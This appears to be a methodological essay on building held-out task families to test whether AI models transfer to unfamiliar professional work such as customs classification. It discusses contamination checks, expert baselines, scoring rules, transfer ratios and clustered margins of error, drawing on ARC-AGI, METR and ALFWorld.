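Some of the fall could be due to difficulty, since Ferraz and colleagues deliberately held out the harder groups. Without training or examples, Ministral completed 8.2% of the easier chores and none of the harder ones. But with four examples per task from a memory covering all six types, it completed 63.5% of the easier chores and 65.0% of the harder ones. So the held-out chores do not seem much harder once a model has seen examples of them, and most of the fall probably happened because they were new to the model.

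The results on ScienceWorld are similar but less striking. After ordinary fine-tuning, the four models scored between 8.2% and 43.5% on the practised topics, so they had less room to fall on the held-out ones, where they scored between 6.3% and 15.6%. Worked examples helped three of the models but not Gemma.

The study used small models that imitated a scripted program, so it is better evidence about splits than about today's models. We shouldn't expect a frontier model's performance in a customs office to fall by the same amount.

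Ferraz and colleagues trained for longer because they noticed that success on held-out groups often kept rising after the usual signal to stop. The decision was reasonable, but it let results on held-out groups influence the training, which is an easy mistake to make. A designer can avoid this by reserving at least two families, one for choices about training and the harness and another for a single final test.

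### Checking that two families are distinct

A test of transfer from classification to valuation means little if the two are really the same job. The ARC Prize Foundation faced a similar problem with its games, each of which had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. As a practical check, *ARC-AGI-3* describes comparing the lengths of computer programs that solve the games. Let L(A) and L(B) be the lengths of separate programs for games A and B, and L(A, B) the length of one program that solves both. The games are probably too alike if

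L(A, B) ≤ ½ × (L(A) + L(B)).

The joint program needs only one copy of a rule that games share. If two games both involve pushing blocks until they hit a wall, they can use the same code for pushing.

But the threshold is very lenient. A program that solves both games also solves each one alone, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for either. If the separate programs are as short as possible, the joint program can be half their combined length only when the two are equally long and the second game adds nothing to the first. Real programs are somewhat longer than necessary, so the check will catch a few more pairs, but it mainly finds near-duplicates.

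Office work has no solution programs, but it does have procedures. A designer could ask an expert to write the shortest manual that would let a competent newcomer do the tasks in each family, and then a single manual for both. The overlap is

s = 1 − L(A, B) / (L(A) + L(B)),

with length now measured in words. It is 0 if the families share nothing and 0.5 if they are identical.

If the manual for classification takes 4,000 words, the one for valuation 5,000 and the joint one 7,200, the overlap is 0.2, which is considerable. If a manual for lease review takes 6,000 words and a joint manual for leases and classification takes 9,700, the overlap is only 0.03. There is no established cut-off. One way to set it is to measure the overlap for some pairs that every expert would call the same job, such as classifying boots and classifying cheese, and for some that every expert would call different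 jobs, then choose a value between the two groups.

A weakness of manuals is that their length depends on the writer and on what the writer considers obvious, so two experts should write them independently. A language model could write them more cheaply, but it might leave out the very information it learned in training.

Learning some tasks in a family should help with the rest, so a more direct check is to measure this transfer. The designer could train a small open model on family A and compare its improvement on family B with the improvement from training on B itself. If training on classification improves valuation by 80% as much as training on valuation does, the two belong in the same family. This check needs a training set for each family, which is expensive. It also becomes circular if the designer uses the model under test, because discarding every family that model transfers to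 would leave only the families it doesn't transfer to. The designer should therefore use a different model and fix the family boundaries before the real test.

The two checks can disagree. In ALFWorld, a manual for heating an object and a manual for cleaning one would differ by little more than the appliance, so the first check would put them in the same family. Yet fine-tuning small models on one set of chores left them poor at the other. In such cases, anyone who wants to claim transfer is safer relying on the manuals, because a sceptic will object that heating a potato and washing it are the same job.

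Distinct families can still contain near-identical tasks. For example, lease review and customs valuation might both include adding up charges in foreign currency. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of AI competitions as a standard for evaluation, describes a stricter rule, under which no test example may be too similar to any training example. It makes sense to apply this rule to individual tasks after choosing the families.

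### Building a novel step

A held-out task family may still consist mostly of familiar steps, so the designer has to add new ones deliberately. The simplest way is to take a real workflow, change one rule and supply a document that states the new rule.

The invented ruling on gift sets with a powered device suits a test because it has one correct answer, the frother's code, and anyone who classifies the set by the old habit will arrive at a specific wrong one, ceramic tableware.

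The ruling has to define a powered device, give the date from which it applies, explicitly override the earlier practice, and cover sets that contain two such devices. Otherwise the test will include questions of interpretation on which experts would disagree, and a wrong code will be weak evidence that the solver failed to adapt.

The ruling should then go where such rulings are normally kept, perhaps fourth in a folder of six notices. As with the shortened GDPval briefs, the request should not hint at the ruling.

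A wrong code on this file could still have several causes. The model might not have found the product sheet, or might not know how to classify sets at all. The control is a twin task, the same file with the rule left unchanged. A third file guards against a solver that applies the newest notice to everything.

| File | Notice in the folder | Goods | Right code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Sets with a powered device take the device's code | Teapot, cups, electric frother | The frother's |
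| Twin | Importers must list powered devices in sets on a separate line of the invoice | Teapot, cups, electric frother | Ceramic tableware |
| Decoy | Sets with a powered device take the device's code | Teapot, cups, bamboo whisk | Ceramic tableware |

The twin also has a notice, because an extra document makes any file slightly harder. Both notices should be about equally long, appear in the same place, and mention sets and powered devices. The invoice should list the frother separately in both files. Then the main difference between the files is whether the notice changes the code. A model that gets the twin right and the changed file wrong can classify the set but has failed to adapt. Both files also require the same number of steps, which matters because the escape-room results show that longer chains are harder in themselves.

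No model or expert should see both files of a pair in the same session, because comparing them would reveal the change. A model can attempt the two files in separate sessions with its memory cleared, but an expert would remember the first file, so each expert should get only one file from each pair.

Before using the files, the designer has to confirm that experts can solve them. For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered a game only if at least two of them independently completed every level. When a game did not meet this standard, the Foundation's staff looked at where people dropped out and watched recordings of their play to find unclear mechanics. The designer of a professional test can do much the same, but needs qualified people to try the tasks.

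Experts have habits too, and a good customs clerk may miss the ruling for the same reason a model does. The designer should not discard the task because of this, since it is a finding about experts. After the attempt, the designer should show the experts the ruling and ask each of them separately which code follows from it. If they now agree, the task is sound; otherwise the ruling needs rewriting.

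Two cheaper checks are also worth running. In the first, the designer removes the ruling and gives the file to another expert, who should now choose ceramic tableware. If the expert still chooses the frother's code, the ruling only restated normal practice. In the second, a model attempts the file without the ruling, to see how often it reaches the new answer by luck. ARC-AGI-3 has a similar safeguard against guessing. Its developers simulated random play and aimed for levels that a random player would win at most once in 10,000 tries. Guessing among ten plausible codes will succeed far more often than that, so a professional test should require the reasons as well as the code.

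A test needs more than one ruling, because thirty files that all depend on the same ruling provide far fewer than thirty independent observations. A model that takes the ruling into account in one file will probably do so in the others. Many changed rules with two or three files each would be better. The changes should also vary in kind, such as new definitions, revised forms and different deadlines, because a developer could easily train a model to look for recent rulings.

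### Showing that the family was unseen

Even if the tasks are good, the result depends on the claim that the model never trained on anything like them. Five common methods can support that claim, but each has gaps.

| Method | What it can rule out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Private authorship | Training on copies of the test | Similar tasks that the developer bought or generated |
| Tasks written after training ended | Any training on these tasks | Older tasks of the same kind |
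| Canary strings | Accidental copies, if they keep the string and the developer filters for it | Rewordings, copies without the string, similar tasks |
| Search of the training data | Copies, rewordings and similar tasks, as far as the search reaches | Anything outside the searched data |
| Developer's commitment to exclude the family | Deliberate training on the family, if the developer keeps its word | Examples already in the pretraining text, and breaches that nobody can check |

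Privately written test tasks stay unseen only if their authors don't share or reuse the material. An accountant who writes test tasks in March may write training tasks for an AI developer in June, and will probably draw on the same cases and habits. The designer can ask authors not to write training tasks for a year or two, and pay them for the work they give up.

Comparing release dates is a more objective way to check whether a model could have seen a task. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?*, gave coding agents the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level. But the model came out after the games, so Rodionov claims only that models have mastered the public set, not new games.

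A tester who uses dates to keep tasks unseen needs to know when all training ended, including reinforcement learning, because the knowledge cutoff that developers publish often refers only to pretraining. Dates also let the tester use real new rules instead of invented ones. For example, if a customs authority changes its treatment of gift sets a month after a developer finishes training a model, the tester can use that change as the novel step and supply the official notice.

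A canary string is a long random code that the author puts in every test document. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete the documents that contain it. If a model can recite the code, it has almost certainly trained on at least one document containing it. Failure to recite the code doesn't show that the tasks were unseen, because a model may train on a document without memorising the code, and anyone who rewords a task will probably leave the code out.

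Searching the training data is the most direct check, but standard filters miss most reworded tasks, as the experiments on Olmo 3 showed. For professional work, the tester should search for the whole task family, meaning any worked example of tariff classification, and should include the RL environments. With a closed model, only the developer has the training data, and handing over the test would undermine the effort to keep it unseen. The developer could let a third party run the search, or the tester could send the developer a description of the family without the tasks.

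A developer can commit to leaving a type of work out of all its training data, including private data that no outsider could search. But few developers would agree to leave out accounting for a test, though they would more readily leave out the work of seed banks. Tests that rely on such commitments will therefore tend to use work of little commercial value, and models may transfer to that work more or less easily than to work that customers want.

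It would be better to choose the task family after training. The developer would freeze the model and give an auditor a list of all the task families in its fine-tuning data and RL environments, and the auditor would pick a family that isn't on the list. The developer wouldn't have to promise to avoid any family during training, and couldn't prepare for the test because nobody would have chosen it yet. The auditor would still need to inspect samples of the data, since the developer might have listed tariff classification as "document processing". Pretraining data is too large to list this way, so it would need a separate search.

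### How the ARC puzzles lost their novelty

The ARC benchmarks show why keeping test tasks secret is not enough. The ARC Prize Foundation kept the scored puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 private, yet it believes that frontier models trained on large numbers of similar puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that they cannot determine whether this was deliberate or how much it helped the models.

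Their main evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code unprompted. But the model could have learned the code legitimately from the hundreds of puzzles the Foundation had published for anyone to use. Its use of the code is therefore no evidence that it had seen the private puzzles, and only weak evidence that it had practised on large numbers of synthetic ones.

Better evidence that synthetic puzzles can help comes from the 2025 competition. The winning team used them heavily, and its model had only 4 billion parameters. But the team also trained the model further on each puzzle during the test, so we can't tell from its score how much the synthetic puzzles contributed.

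Disclosing what a system was trained on makes such results easier to interpret. When OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* stated that the system had trained on the public training set. Readers could therefore take the score as evidence that o3 could solve new puzzles of a kind it had practised, which is a much more modest claim than that it could solve an unfamiliar kind of problem.

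ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The Foundation reversed this balance in ARC-AGI-3, which has 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games form a semi-private set for testing commercial models, and the other half form a fully private set for the Foundation's competition. The private games use a wider range of mechanics than the public ones and overlap little with them. The Foundation also refuses to report public scores on its official leaderboard. To show how little public scores mean, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

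Professional tests could copy this design. A designer might publish a few tasks from tariff classification to show the format, and draw the private, scored tasks from families that can't be guessed from the public examples. Training on the public tasks would then help little with the private ones.

The public and private scores can't be compared directly. If a model gets 80% on the public tasks and 50% on the private ones, the private families may be less familiar or simply harder. The Foundation's own statements about difficulty differ. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, but in its current testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set. Comparing expert scores on the public and private sets would help to separate difficulty from familiarity.

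An unusual private set also can't stop a developer from generating thousands of small games of every kind and training on them. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting. The leaderboard's rule against specially prepared systems is hard to enforce when the training data is secret. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the semi-private games in September 2026 with a plain harness, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* does not examine whether the model's training included similar games.

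### Leakage through repeated testing

Testing a closed model means sending the tasks to the developer's computers. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain this data, and it turns off web search because a query could expose part of a puzzle online. It calls the set semi-private because it acknowledges that some leakage is still possible. It also plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

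ARC Prize tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores to help detect leaks. It reasons that models are more likely to have overfitted to the public tasks, so a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This works best for mid-range scores, because a model that scores almost 100% on both sets will have almost no gap, whether or not anything leaked.

Scores can reveal information about a test even if its tasks stay secret. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a test of 150 tasks, and every version would succeed half the time in the long run. Each score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the best of the 20 scores will on average be between 7 and 8 points too high. If the developer releases that version and quotes its score, the apparent improvement is luck. If the versions did differ in ability, the developer would also gradually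 select for whatever suits this particular test.

ARC Prize tells developers not to use its evaluations as a development tool. A professional test could go further by allowing only one attempt per released model and reporting how many versions the developer submitted. Testers should also keep some task families in reserve. Once they have sent a family to several developers, they can make it a public example and replace it with an unused one.

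### Firms that sell both training and tests

Some of the companies best able to write professional tests also sell training material. Two examples are Mechanize, which published GBA Eval, and Mercor, whose researchers produced *The AI Productivity Index*. Both companies already have the experts and software needed for tests and training material.

A company might sell its test answers, but a more realistic worry is that the same lawyers, working from the same templates, might write 50 tasks for the test and 5,000 for a customer's training. The customer's model would then be well trained on the kinds of task in the test, even though no test task had leaked. The company would also have a commercial interest in a benchmark that its own environments help models to pass. None of this shows that either company has done these things.

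Even ARC Prize, a nonprofit, has some of these connections. *ARC-AGI-3* thanks Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, for helping to brainstorm early game concepts. ARC Prize's donors include AI laboratories. Its policy is to disclose all donors, deny them special access to the private and semi-private tasks, and keep staff with an interest in a laboratory out of decisions about testing it.

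Anyone judging a commercial benchmark should ask the company to disclose, above all, which task families it has sold training material in and to which developers. If a developer bought tasks from a family in the test, that family is not held out for its models, though it can still be a fair test of other developers' models.

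## Setting the expert baseline and scoring transfer

Suppose a model passes 60% of the tasks in families it trained on and 36% of the tasks in held-out families. As with the private ARC games, part of the drop may occur because the held-out tasks are harder. Testers can estimate that part by giving the same tasks to people, but the estimate depends on who those people are. A customs valuation specialist will find a valuation file much easier than a tax accountant will.

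### How well people transfer

People also transfer skills poorly between distant fields, so a tester should not assume that an expert would do well on unfamiliar work. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained a few people to estimate the areas of rectangles, telling them the true area after each guess. After one or two thousand guesses they had improved considerably, but nearly all of them had improved less at estimating other shapes, and some had not improved at all. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task probably improves performance on another only where the two have elements in common, such as a remembered standard of size or a habit of correcting for low guesses.

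Psychologists have long disagreed about how often people transfer what they learn. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, a chapter on learning in schools, describes one group who find almost no evidence of transfer and another who find it everywhere once they know where to look. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), blamed the disagreement on comparisons between unlike cases. Their taxonomy of transfer has nine dimensions. Three concern what transfers: the kind of skill, the change in performance measured, and how much the person has to remember unaided. The other six concern the setting: the field of knowledge, the place, the time since learning, the purpose, the social situation and the medium. They thought it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, because the evidence for transfer is substantial for some conditions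 and missing for others.

Under this scheme, an accountant who attempts a customs valuation makes a smaller move than "a different profession" suggests. The field of knowledge is new, but the accountant still works at a desk, for a client, with written rules.

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, are much less hopeful about far transfer, which is transfer between loosely related fields, such as from algebra to Chinese. Their analysis pooled 14 meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants, of programmes such as memory exercises, chess, music lessons and video games. The average far-transfer effect was small, at 0.12 standard deviations, and fell to zero when they corrected for publication bias and counted only studies whose control group also did some activity. Training did transfer to closely related tasks. However, the programmes were fairly short and meant to raise general mental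 ability, so we cannot infer from them how a lawyer with 15 years' experience would manage at a customs office.

*Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) draws a useful distinction between routine and adaptive experts. Routine experts are fast and accurate while materials and conditions stay the same. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedure works, so they can change it when conditions change. An amateur gardener can raise African violets for years in a greenhouse with automatic temperature and humidity control and learn very little about the plants. A farmer who has to cope with strange weather and crop disease learns much more. Hatano and Inagaki speculated that variation in the work helps to produce adaptive experts.

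Extraordinary routine skill can be narrow. Hatano found that the best abacus experts could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards because they pictured the digits on an abacus, but their memory for letters and names of fruit was ordinary.

"Expert" is therefore too vague to describe the people in a baseline. A clerk whose office handles the same few hundred products every month may be a routine expert, and may do worse on the new gift-set ruling than a colleague at a busy port. Testers should recruit from several workplaces and record how varied each person's work has been. They can also compare experts' results on the changed files with their results on the twins, as they do for models.

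### A specialist and a newcomer

One baseline should come from specialists in the held-out family, such as clerks who value shipments every day. Their results show how well a person can do the tasks with the materials supplied. If they pass only 30%, the tester should check the tasks before drawing conclusions about any model. But specialists have years of practice at the work that the model's training left out, so a model that scores lower may still have adapted well.

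The other baseline should come from competent professionals in an adjacent field, whose position is closer to the model's. For customs valuation, they might be tax accountants, who are used to invoices and written rules but have never valued a shipment. Both groups and the model should get the same documents, and both groups should have the same time limit.

Suppose the specialists pass 72% of the held-out tasks and the accountants, who are capable but new to the work, pass 45%. A model that passes 36% has adapted less well than the accountants. One that passes 60% has adapted better than they did but is not yet as good as a specialist. If a model passes 75%, the tester should check again whether the task family was really held out, because the model either generalises extremely well or has trained on similar tasks.

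An experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, shows how much a human baseline can depend on who sets it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave a few real problems from METR's own code to the staff who maintained it and to outside contractors. The contractors were skilled programmers, yet they took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81. The success rates of three AI models fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The maintainers knew things about the code that nobody had written down, so neither the contractors nor the models could look them up. The sample was tiny and the models are now old, but the same explanation is likely to apply in other workplaces.

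The accountants are also an imperfect match for the model. Its pretraining data probably included customs manuals, which the accountants have not read. The accountants also learn during the test, so by the fifth valuation file they are no longer newcomers, whereas a model whose memory the tester clears between files starts afresh each time. To account for this, the tester can limit each accountant to one or two files from a family, or report results on the first file separately.

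### Running the expert baseline

*Think Fast* (2026) reports that 140 skilled people made 563 attempts at HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, in a computing environment matched to the AI agent's. METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating, and Kwa and colleagues excluded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. Professional baselines need the same precautions, since the work of an accountant who secretly used a chatbot would not show how well a human performs unaided.

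The pay scheme was another problem. METR paid bonuses for success and speed, so a contractor who was stuck could earn more by guessing or giving up and moving to the next task. METR paid people for up to 8 hours per task, but by the measure it uses for models, their success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low. It would be better to pay for the hours worked, add a bonus for correct work, and ask anyone who stops early why they did.

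The time limit needs a trial run. If it is only just long enough for the specialists, the newcomers may spend all of it reading the rules, and their low score will show only that they ran out of time. Giving both groups a longer limit and recording how long each person took avoids this.

When a tester cannot afford an expert baseline, a licensing exam may be a substitute. Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman, writing for the OECD, suggest using the pass mark as the human standard when data on human candidates are missing. But a licence certifies minimum competence, which Ackerman, in another OECD chapter, distinguishes from expertise. A person who passes can also probably do related work that the exam left out. Staneva and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a machine, because its success on one task may not come from a general ability that would help with others.

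The tester then has to publish enough for others to judge the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the tester recruited them, what resources they had and how the participants' test differed from the model's. A report on a professional test should also give the number of participants who had worked in the task family before.

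### Scoring an attempt

The scoring rule can make the same transfer gap look several times larger or smaller. Suppose each task has a rubric with ten criteria, and the model meets each criterion 95% of the time on task families it was trained on and 90% of the time on held-out families. With partial credit, its score drops by 5 points. If a pass requires all ten criteria, its pass rate drops by about 25 points, from 60% (0.95¹⁰) to 35% (0.90¹⁰), assuming that it meets or misses each criterion independently.

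Both the strict pass and partial credit are valid measures. The strict pass is closer to the value of the work, because an importer who receives a declaration with one wrong code may still have to pay a penalty. Partial credit shows how close the model came to a full pass and uses more of the information in each attempt. I'd make the strict pass the main result and publish the criterion scores beside it, with the criterion for any novel step listed separately. The tester has to score the experts by the same rule as the model, because a rubric with 20 criteria is harder to satisfy completely than one with five.

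Experts are the natural judges, but they are expensive and often disagree, as they did in GDPval. A model judge is cheaper, but its error rates may differ between task families. Suppose it accepts 95% of good work in every family, but also accepts 5% of bad work in the trained families and 20% in the held-out ones, where its subject knowledge is weaker. True pass rates of 60% and 36% would then appear as 59% and 47%, halving the gap from 24 percentage points to 12. Experts should grade a sample from both groups of families, without knowing whose work it is, to detect this bias.

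Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because it can make the same mistake about customs law every time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats repeated verdicts by one model as correlated. By its formula, five verdicts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

The model should attempt each task several times, because it can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task. The score should be the average over the attempts, not the best of them. If a model had a 36% chance of success on every held-out task, it would succeed at least once in eight attempts 97% of the time, so scoring the best attempt would nearly erase the gap. Experts usually get one attempt, since they would remember the file on a second.

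*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the variation in scores into differences between tasks and an agent's inconsistency on a single task. More attempts at each task reduce only the variation caused by inconsistency, so after a few attempts per task, the money is better spent on new tasks.

The harness and budget should stay the same across all families, since a harness can greatly change a model's score on one ARC-AGI-3 game and have no effect on another. A time limit in hours is a poor constraint on a model that reads a tariff schedule in seconds, so the tester can instead cap the computation or cost of each attempt. The tester can then rerun a sample with twice the budget. If the held-out score rises much more than the trained score, part of the gap between them was due to too small a budget.

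### The gap and the ratio

Let M be the model's pass rate and E the specialists' pass rate, with T for the trained families and H for the held-out ones. The raw transfer gap is

G = M(T) − M(H).

In the example, G = 60 − 36 = 24 percentage points. Now suppose that specialists pass 80% of the tasks in the trained families and 72% in the held-out families, with different specialists for each family. They are all doing their own jobs, so their 8-point drop suggests that the held-out tasks are somewhat harder. The expert-adjusted ratio allows for this:

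R = (M(H) / E(H)) / (M(T) / E(T)) = (36/72) / (60/80) = 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67.

The model passes three-quarters as many tasks as the specialists on familiar work and half as many on unfamiliar work. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a transfer ratio of two-thirds. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model did as well relative to the specialists on unfamiliar work as on familiar work.

The newcomers' ratio is the benchmark for judging whether 0.67 is good or bad. If they pass 80% of tasks in their own field, like the other specialists there, and 45% on the held-out families, their ratio is (45/72) / (80/80) = 0.63. A model with a ratio of 0.67 would pass fewer of the held-out tasks than the newcomers but keep slightly more of its performance relative to specialists, which the 24-point gap alone would not show.

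A model can get a perfect ratio of 1 and still be too weak to use, for example if it passes 12% of the trained tasks and 10.8% of the held-out ones. A developer could also raise the ratio by making the model worse at the trained work. The tester should therefore always publish the four pass rates along with the ratio.

Careless experts also distort the ratio. If specialists get bored and cut short a quarter of the attempts that would have passed in the held-out families, E(H) falls from 72% to 54% and the ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.89, even though the model's performance hasn't changed.

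The ratio also depends on the scoring rule. Under the earlier assumption of ten independent criteria, pass rates of 60%, 36%, 80% and 72% correspond to meeting each criterion about 95%, 90%, 98% and 97% of the time. With partial credit, the ratio would be 0.96. Two testers scoring the same work could therefore report that the model lost a third of its standing relative to the expert or almost none of it, depending on whether they gave partial credit, so the ratio can't be interpreted without its scoring rule.

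### Why the number of families matters

A test with 200 held-out tasks looks large. If the tasks were independent and the model passed 36% of them, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 200) = 0.067,

or about 7 points either way. But tasks in one family are not fully independent, for the same reason that files about one ruling are not, so 25 valuations tell us less than 25 tasks from different jobs.

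Survey statisticians have a correction for this, the design effect, which is the true variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if every observation were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

D = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Here m is the number of tasks per family, and r is the within-family correlation, the share of the total variation that lies between families. The margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of D. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the correction as a sliding scale, from counting a whole family as one observation when r is 1 to counting every task in full when r is 0.

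The table shows the effect for r = 0.2. The last column assumes the same number of trained families and tasks, with a pass rate of 60%.

| 200 held-out tasks | Design effect | Equivalent independent tasks | Margin on the 36% | Margin on the 24-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly treated as independent | 1 | 200 | ±7 | ±10 |
| 8 families of 25 | 5.8 | 34 | ±16 | ±23 |
| 40 families of 5 | 1.8 | 111 | ±9 | ±13 |

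With eight families, the 24-point gap is barely distinguishable from zero. The ratio R is just as uncertain. If the held-out pass rate could be anywhere from 20% to 52%, R could range from 0.37 to 0.96, even ignoring the uncertainty in the other three pass rates.

Writing more tasks for the same eight families barely reduces the margin. Doubling the number to 50 per family lowers it from 16 points to about 15.5, and an unlimited number would still leave it at about 15, because the test would still cover only eight families. These margins apply only if the tester wants to generalise to other families. A firm that will use the model only for those eight kinds of work can treat them as the whole population, which gives a margin of about 6 points.

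The correlation of 0.2 is invented, and real ones can be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each of its rules. Questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, so the design effect was about 40. Accounting for this raised the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5, and three leading models that had seemed rankable could no longer be statistically separated. Those questions were variants of one another, so properly written professional tasks should correlate less, but a tester has to estimate the correlation from a pilot.

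Even the corrected margin is too narrow when there are few families, because the multiplier of 1.96 suits large samples. With eight families, the t-distribution gives a multiplier of about 2.36, which widens the margin from 16 points to 19. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters for this kind of correction. It puts the false-alarm rate with 11 to 20 clusters at 8% to 12%, instead of the intended 5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the standard clustered intervals for small tests and favours a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly.

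METR's design is better. HCAST has 189 tasks in 78 families, or fewer than three per family on average. To calculate margins of error, Kwa and colleagues used a hierarchical bootstrap, which randomly samples families, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and repeats the calculation 10,000 times. They also gave each task in a large family less weight, so that a family with many crossword puzzles would not dominate the result.

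The obstacle is the amount of human time required. If each task took seven hours, as in GDPval, having one specialist and one newcomer attempt each of 200 tasks would take 2,800 hours. That is slightly more than the 2,529 hours of human work behind the METR study, and it excludes the trained families and the grading. Forty families also need 40 groups of specialists, preferably with at least two people in each. If one person did all five valuation files, the baseline would reflect that person's performance rather than that of specialists in general.

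Using shorter tasks is probably the best way to save resources. If the aim is to measure transfer, a tester who has to choose between long tasks in eight families and one-hour tasks in 40 families should choose the one-hour tasks.

### Matching tasks on difficulty

Experts' pass rates don't fully account for differences in task difficulty. With a generous time limit, experts might pass 80% of both the trained and the held-out tasks but take twice as long over the held-out ones. The tester can prevent this by choosing trained and held-out tasks that take experts about equally long, or adjust for the difference in time afterwards.

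Kwa and colleagues modelled the chance of success as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Here t is the time that successful people took, h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The tester can fit this curve to the trained families and use it to predict the held-out score. Suppose h comes out at four hours and β at 0.6, with natural logarithms. The model should then pass 60% of two-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks. If the trained tasks took two hours and the held-out tasks four, length accounts for 10 points of the 24-point gap. The other 14 need another explanation.

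In METR's data, the time people took on a task explained model performance well overall, but tasks that took people equally long varied widely in difficulty for models. An invoice with 300 simple lines takes a clerk all afternoon but may be easy for a model. On METR's shorter tasks, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Kwa and colleagues also counted only the times of people who succeeded, which makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because the slowest people tend to fail. If the held-out tasks are the hard ones, matching them to trained tasks by these times will leave the held-out tasks harder, and the model will seem to transfer worse than it does.

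A second approach is to rate what each task demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built detailed rubrics for this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Nature, 2026). *Scales++* (2025) reuses them and describes 18 rubrics for abilities and kinds of knowledge, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences. GPT-4o rates each task from 0 to 5 on each rubric. A valuation file might get 3 for quantitative reasoning and 4 for identifying relevant information, and the tester would look for tasks the model was trained on that have similar ratings.

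The ratings describe the task and don't depend on which people or models have attempted it, so they avoid some of the problems with completion times. Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to train programs called assessors to predict whether a model will succeed on a task it has not attempted. An assessor trained on the familiar task families could predict the model's held-out score from the ratings alone, and the tester could compare that prediction with the actual score, as with the time curve.

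Tasks with similar ratings can still differ in how familiar they are to a model. Contract law and customs law might both get 3 for knowledge of the social sciences, but a model has probably read far more about contracts. The annotator is also a language model, and may underrate difficult steps. The template described in *Scales++* gives the annotator the task's prompt, but for professional work it would need the whole file, since a two-line request can come with 80 pages of rulings. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every such taxonomy reflects the culture of the people who made it. Specialists should check a sample of the ratings in each family.

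Atypicality, one of the additional scales from Zhou and colleagues, is a poor choice for matching. They connect it with contaminated benchmarks and models tuned too closely to a test. Choosing held-out tasks as typical as the trained ones would remove some of the unfamiliarity that the test is supposed to measure. Volume, another of the scales, is worth matching because a longer file is harder whether or not the work is new.

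Strict matching can also leave too little to test. If only the simplest valuations resemble the classification tasks in time and demands, the matched score covers only simple valuations, and any family with no match drops out. A tester who starts with 40 families and keeps 12 has replaced one source of error with another. Matching roughly when choosing the tasks, keeping every family, and publishing the results with and without the adjustment is safer.

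## What transfer experiments have found

In 2021, Google, for its model FLAN, and the BigScience project, for T0, sorted dozens of language datasets into groups, such as summarisation and question answering, and kept whole groups out of training. Both models improved on the excluded groups, although a language dataset covers far less than a job does.

Researchers now run similar experiments on agents. They train a finished model further on one set of tasks and compare its scores on other tests before and after. They don't need to know everything in the model's original training, because both versions share it. But a task family left out of the extra training is not necessarily fully held out. The model may have practised it earlier, and the extra training may only have helped it use what it had already learned.

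### Training in simulated workplaces

Two companies that sell training data have published experiments of this kind. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie et al., 2026), a team at Surge AI trained GLM 4.6, a large open model, on customer support tasks for a fictional computer-parts retailer. The model could use 23 tools to search and change more than 2,500 records, including orders, warranties and company policies. The team randomly assigned 1,000 tasks to training and 150 to testing. The model attempted each training task 16 times, and a language model rewarded each attempt based on the share of an expert's criteria it met. The table gives percentage scores before and after one pass through the training tasks.

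| Test | Before | After | Distance from the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft's 150 test tasks | 25.4 | 36.8 | New items in the same workplace |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7 | 76.1 | Customer service for another shop |
| BFCL Parallel | 91.0 | 95.5 | Several tool calls at once, with no job around them |
| Toolathlon | 18.8 | 25.6 | Mostly other kinds of work, also done with tools |

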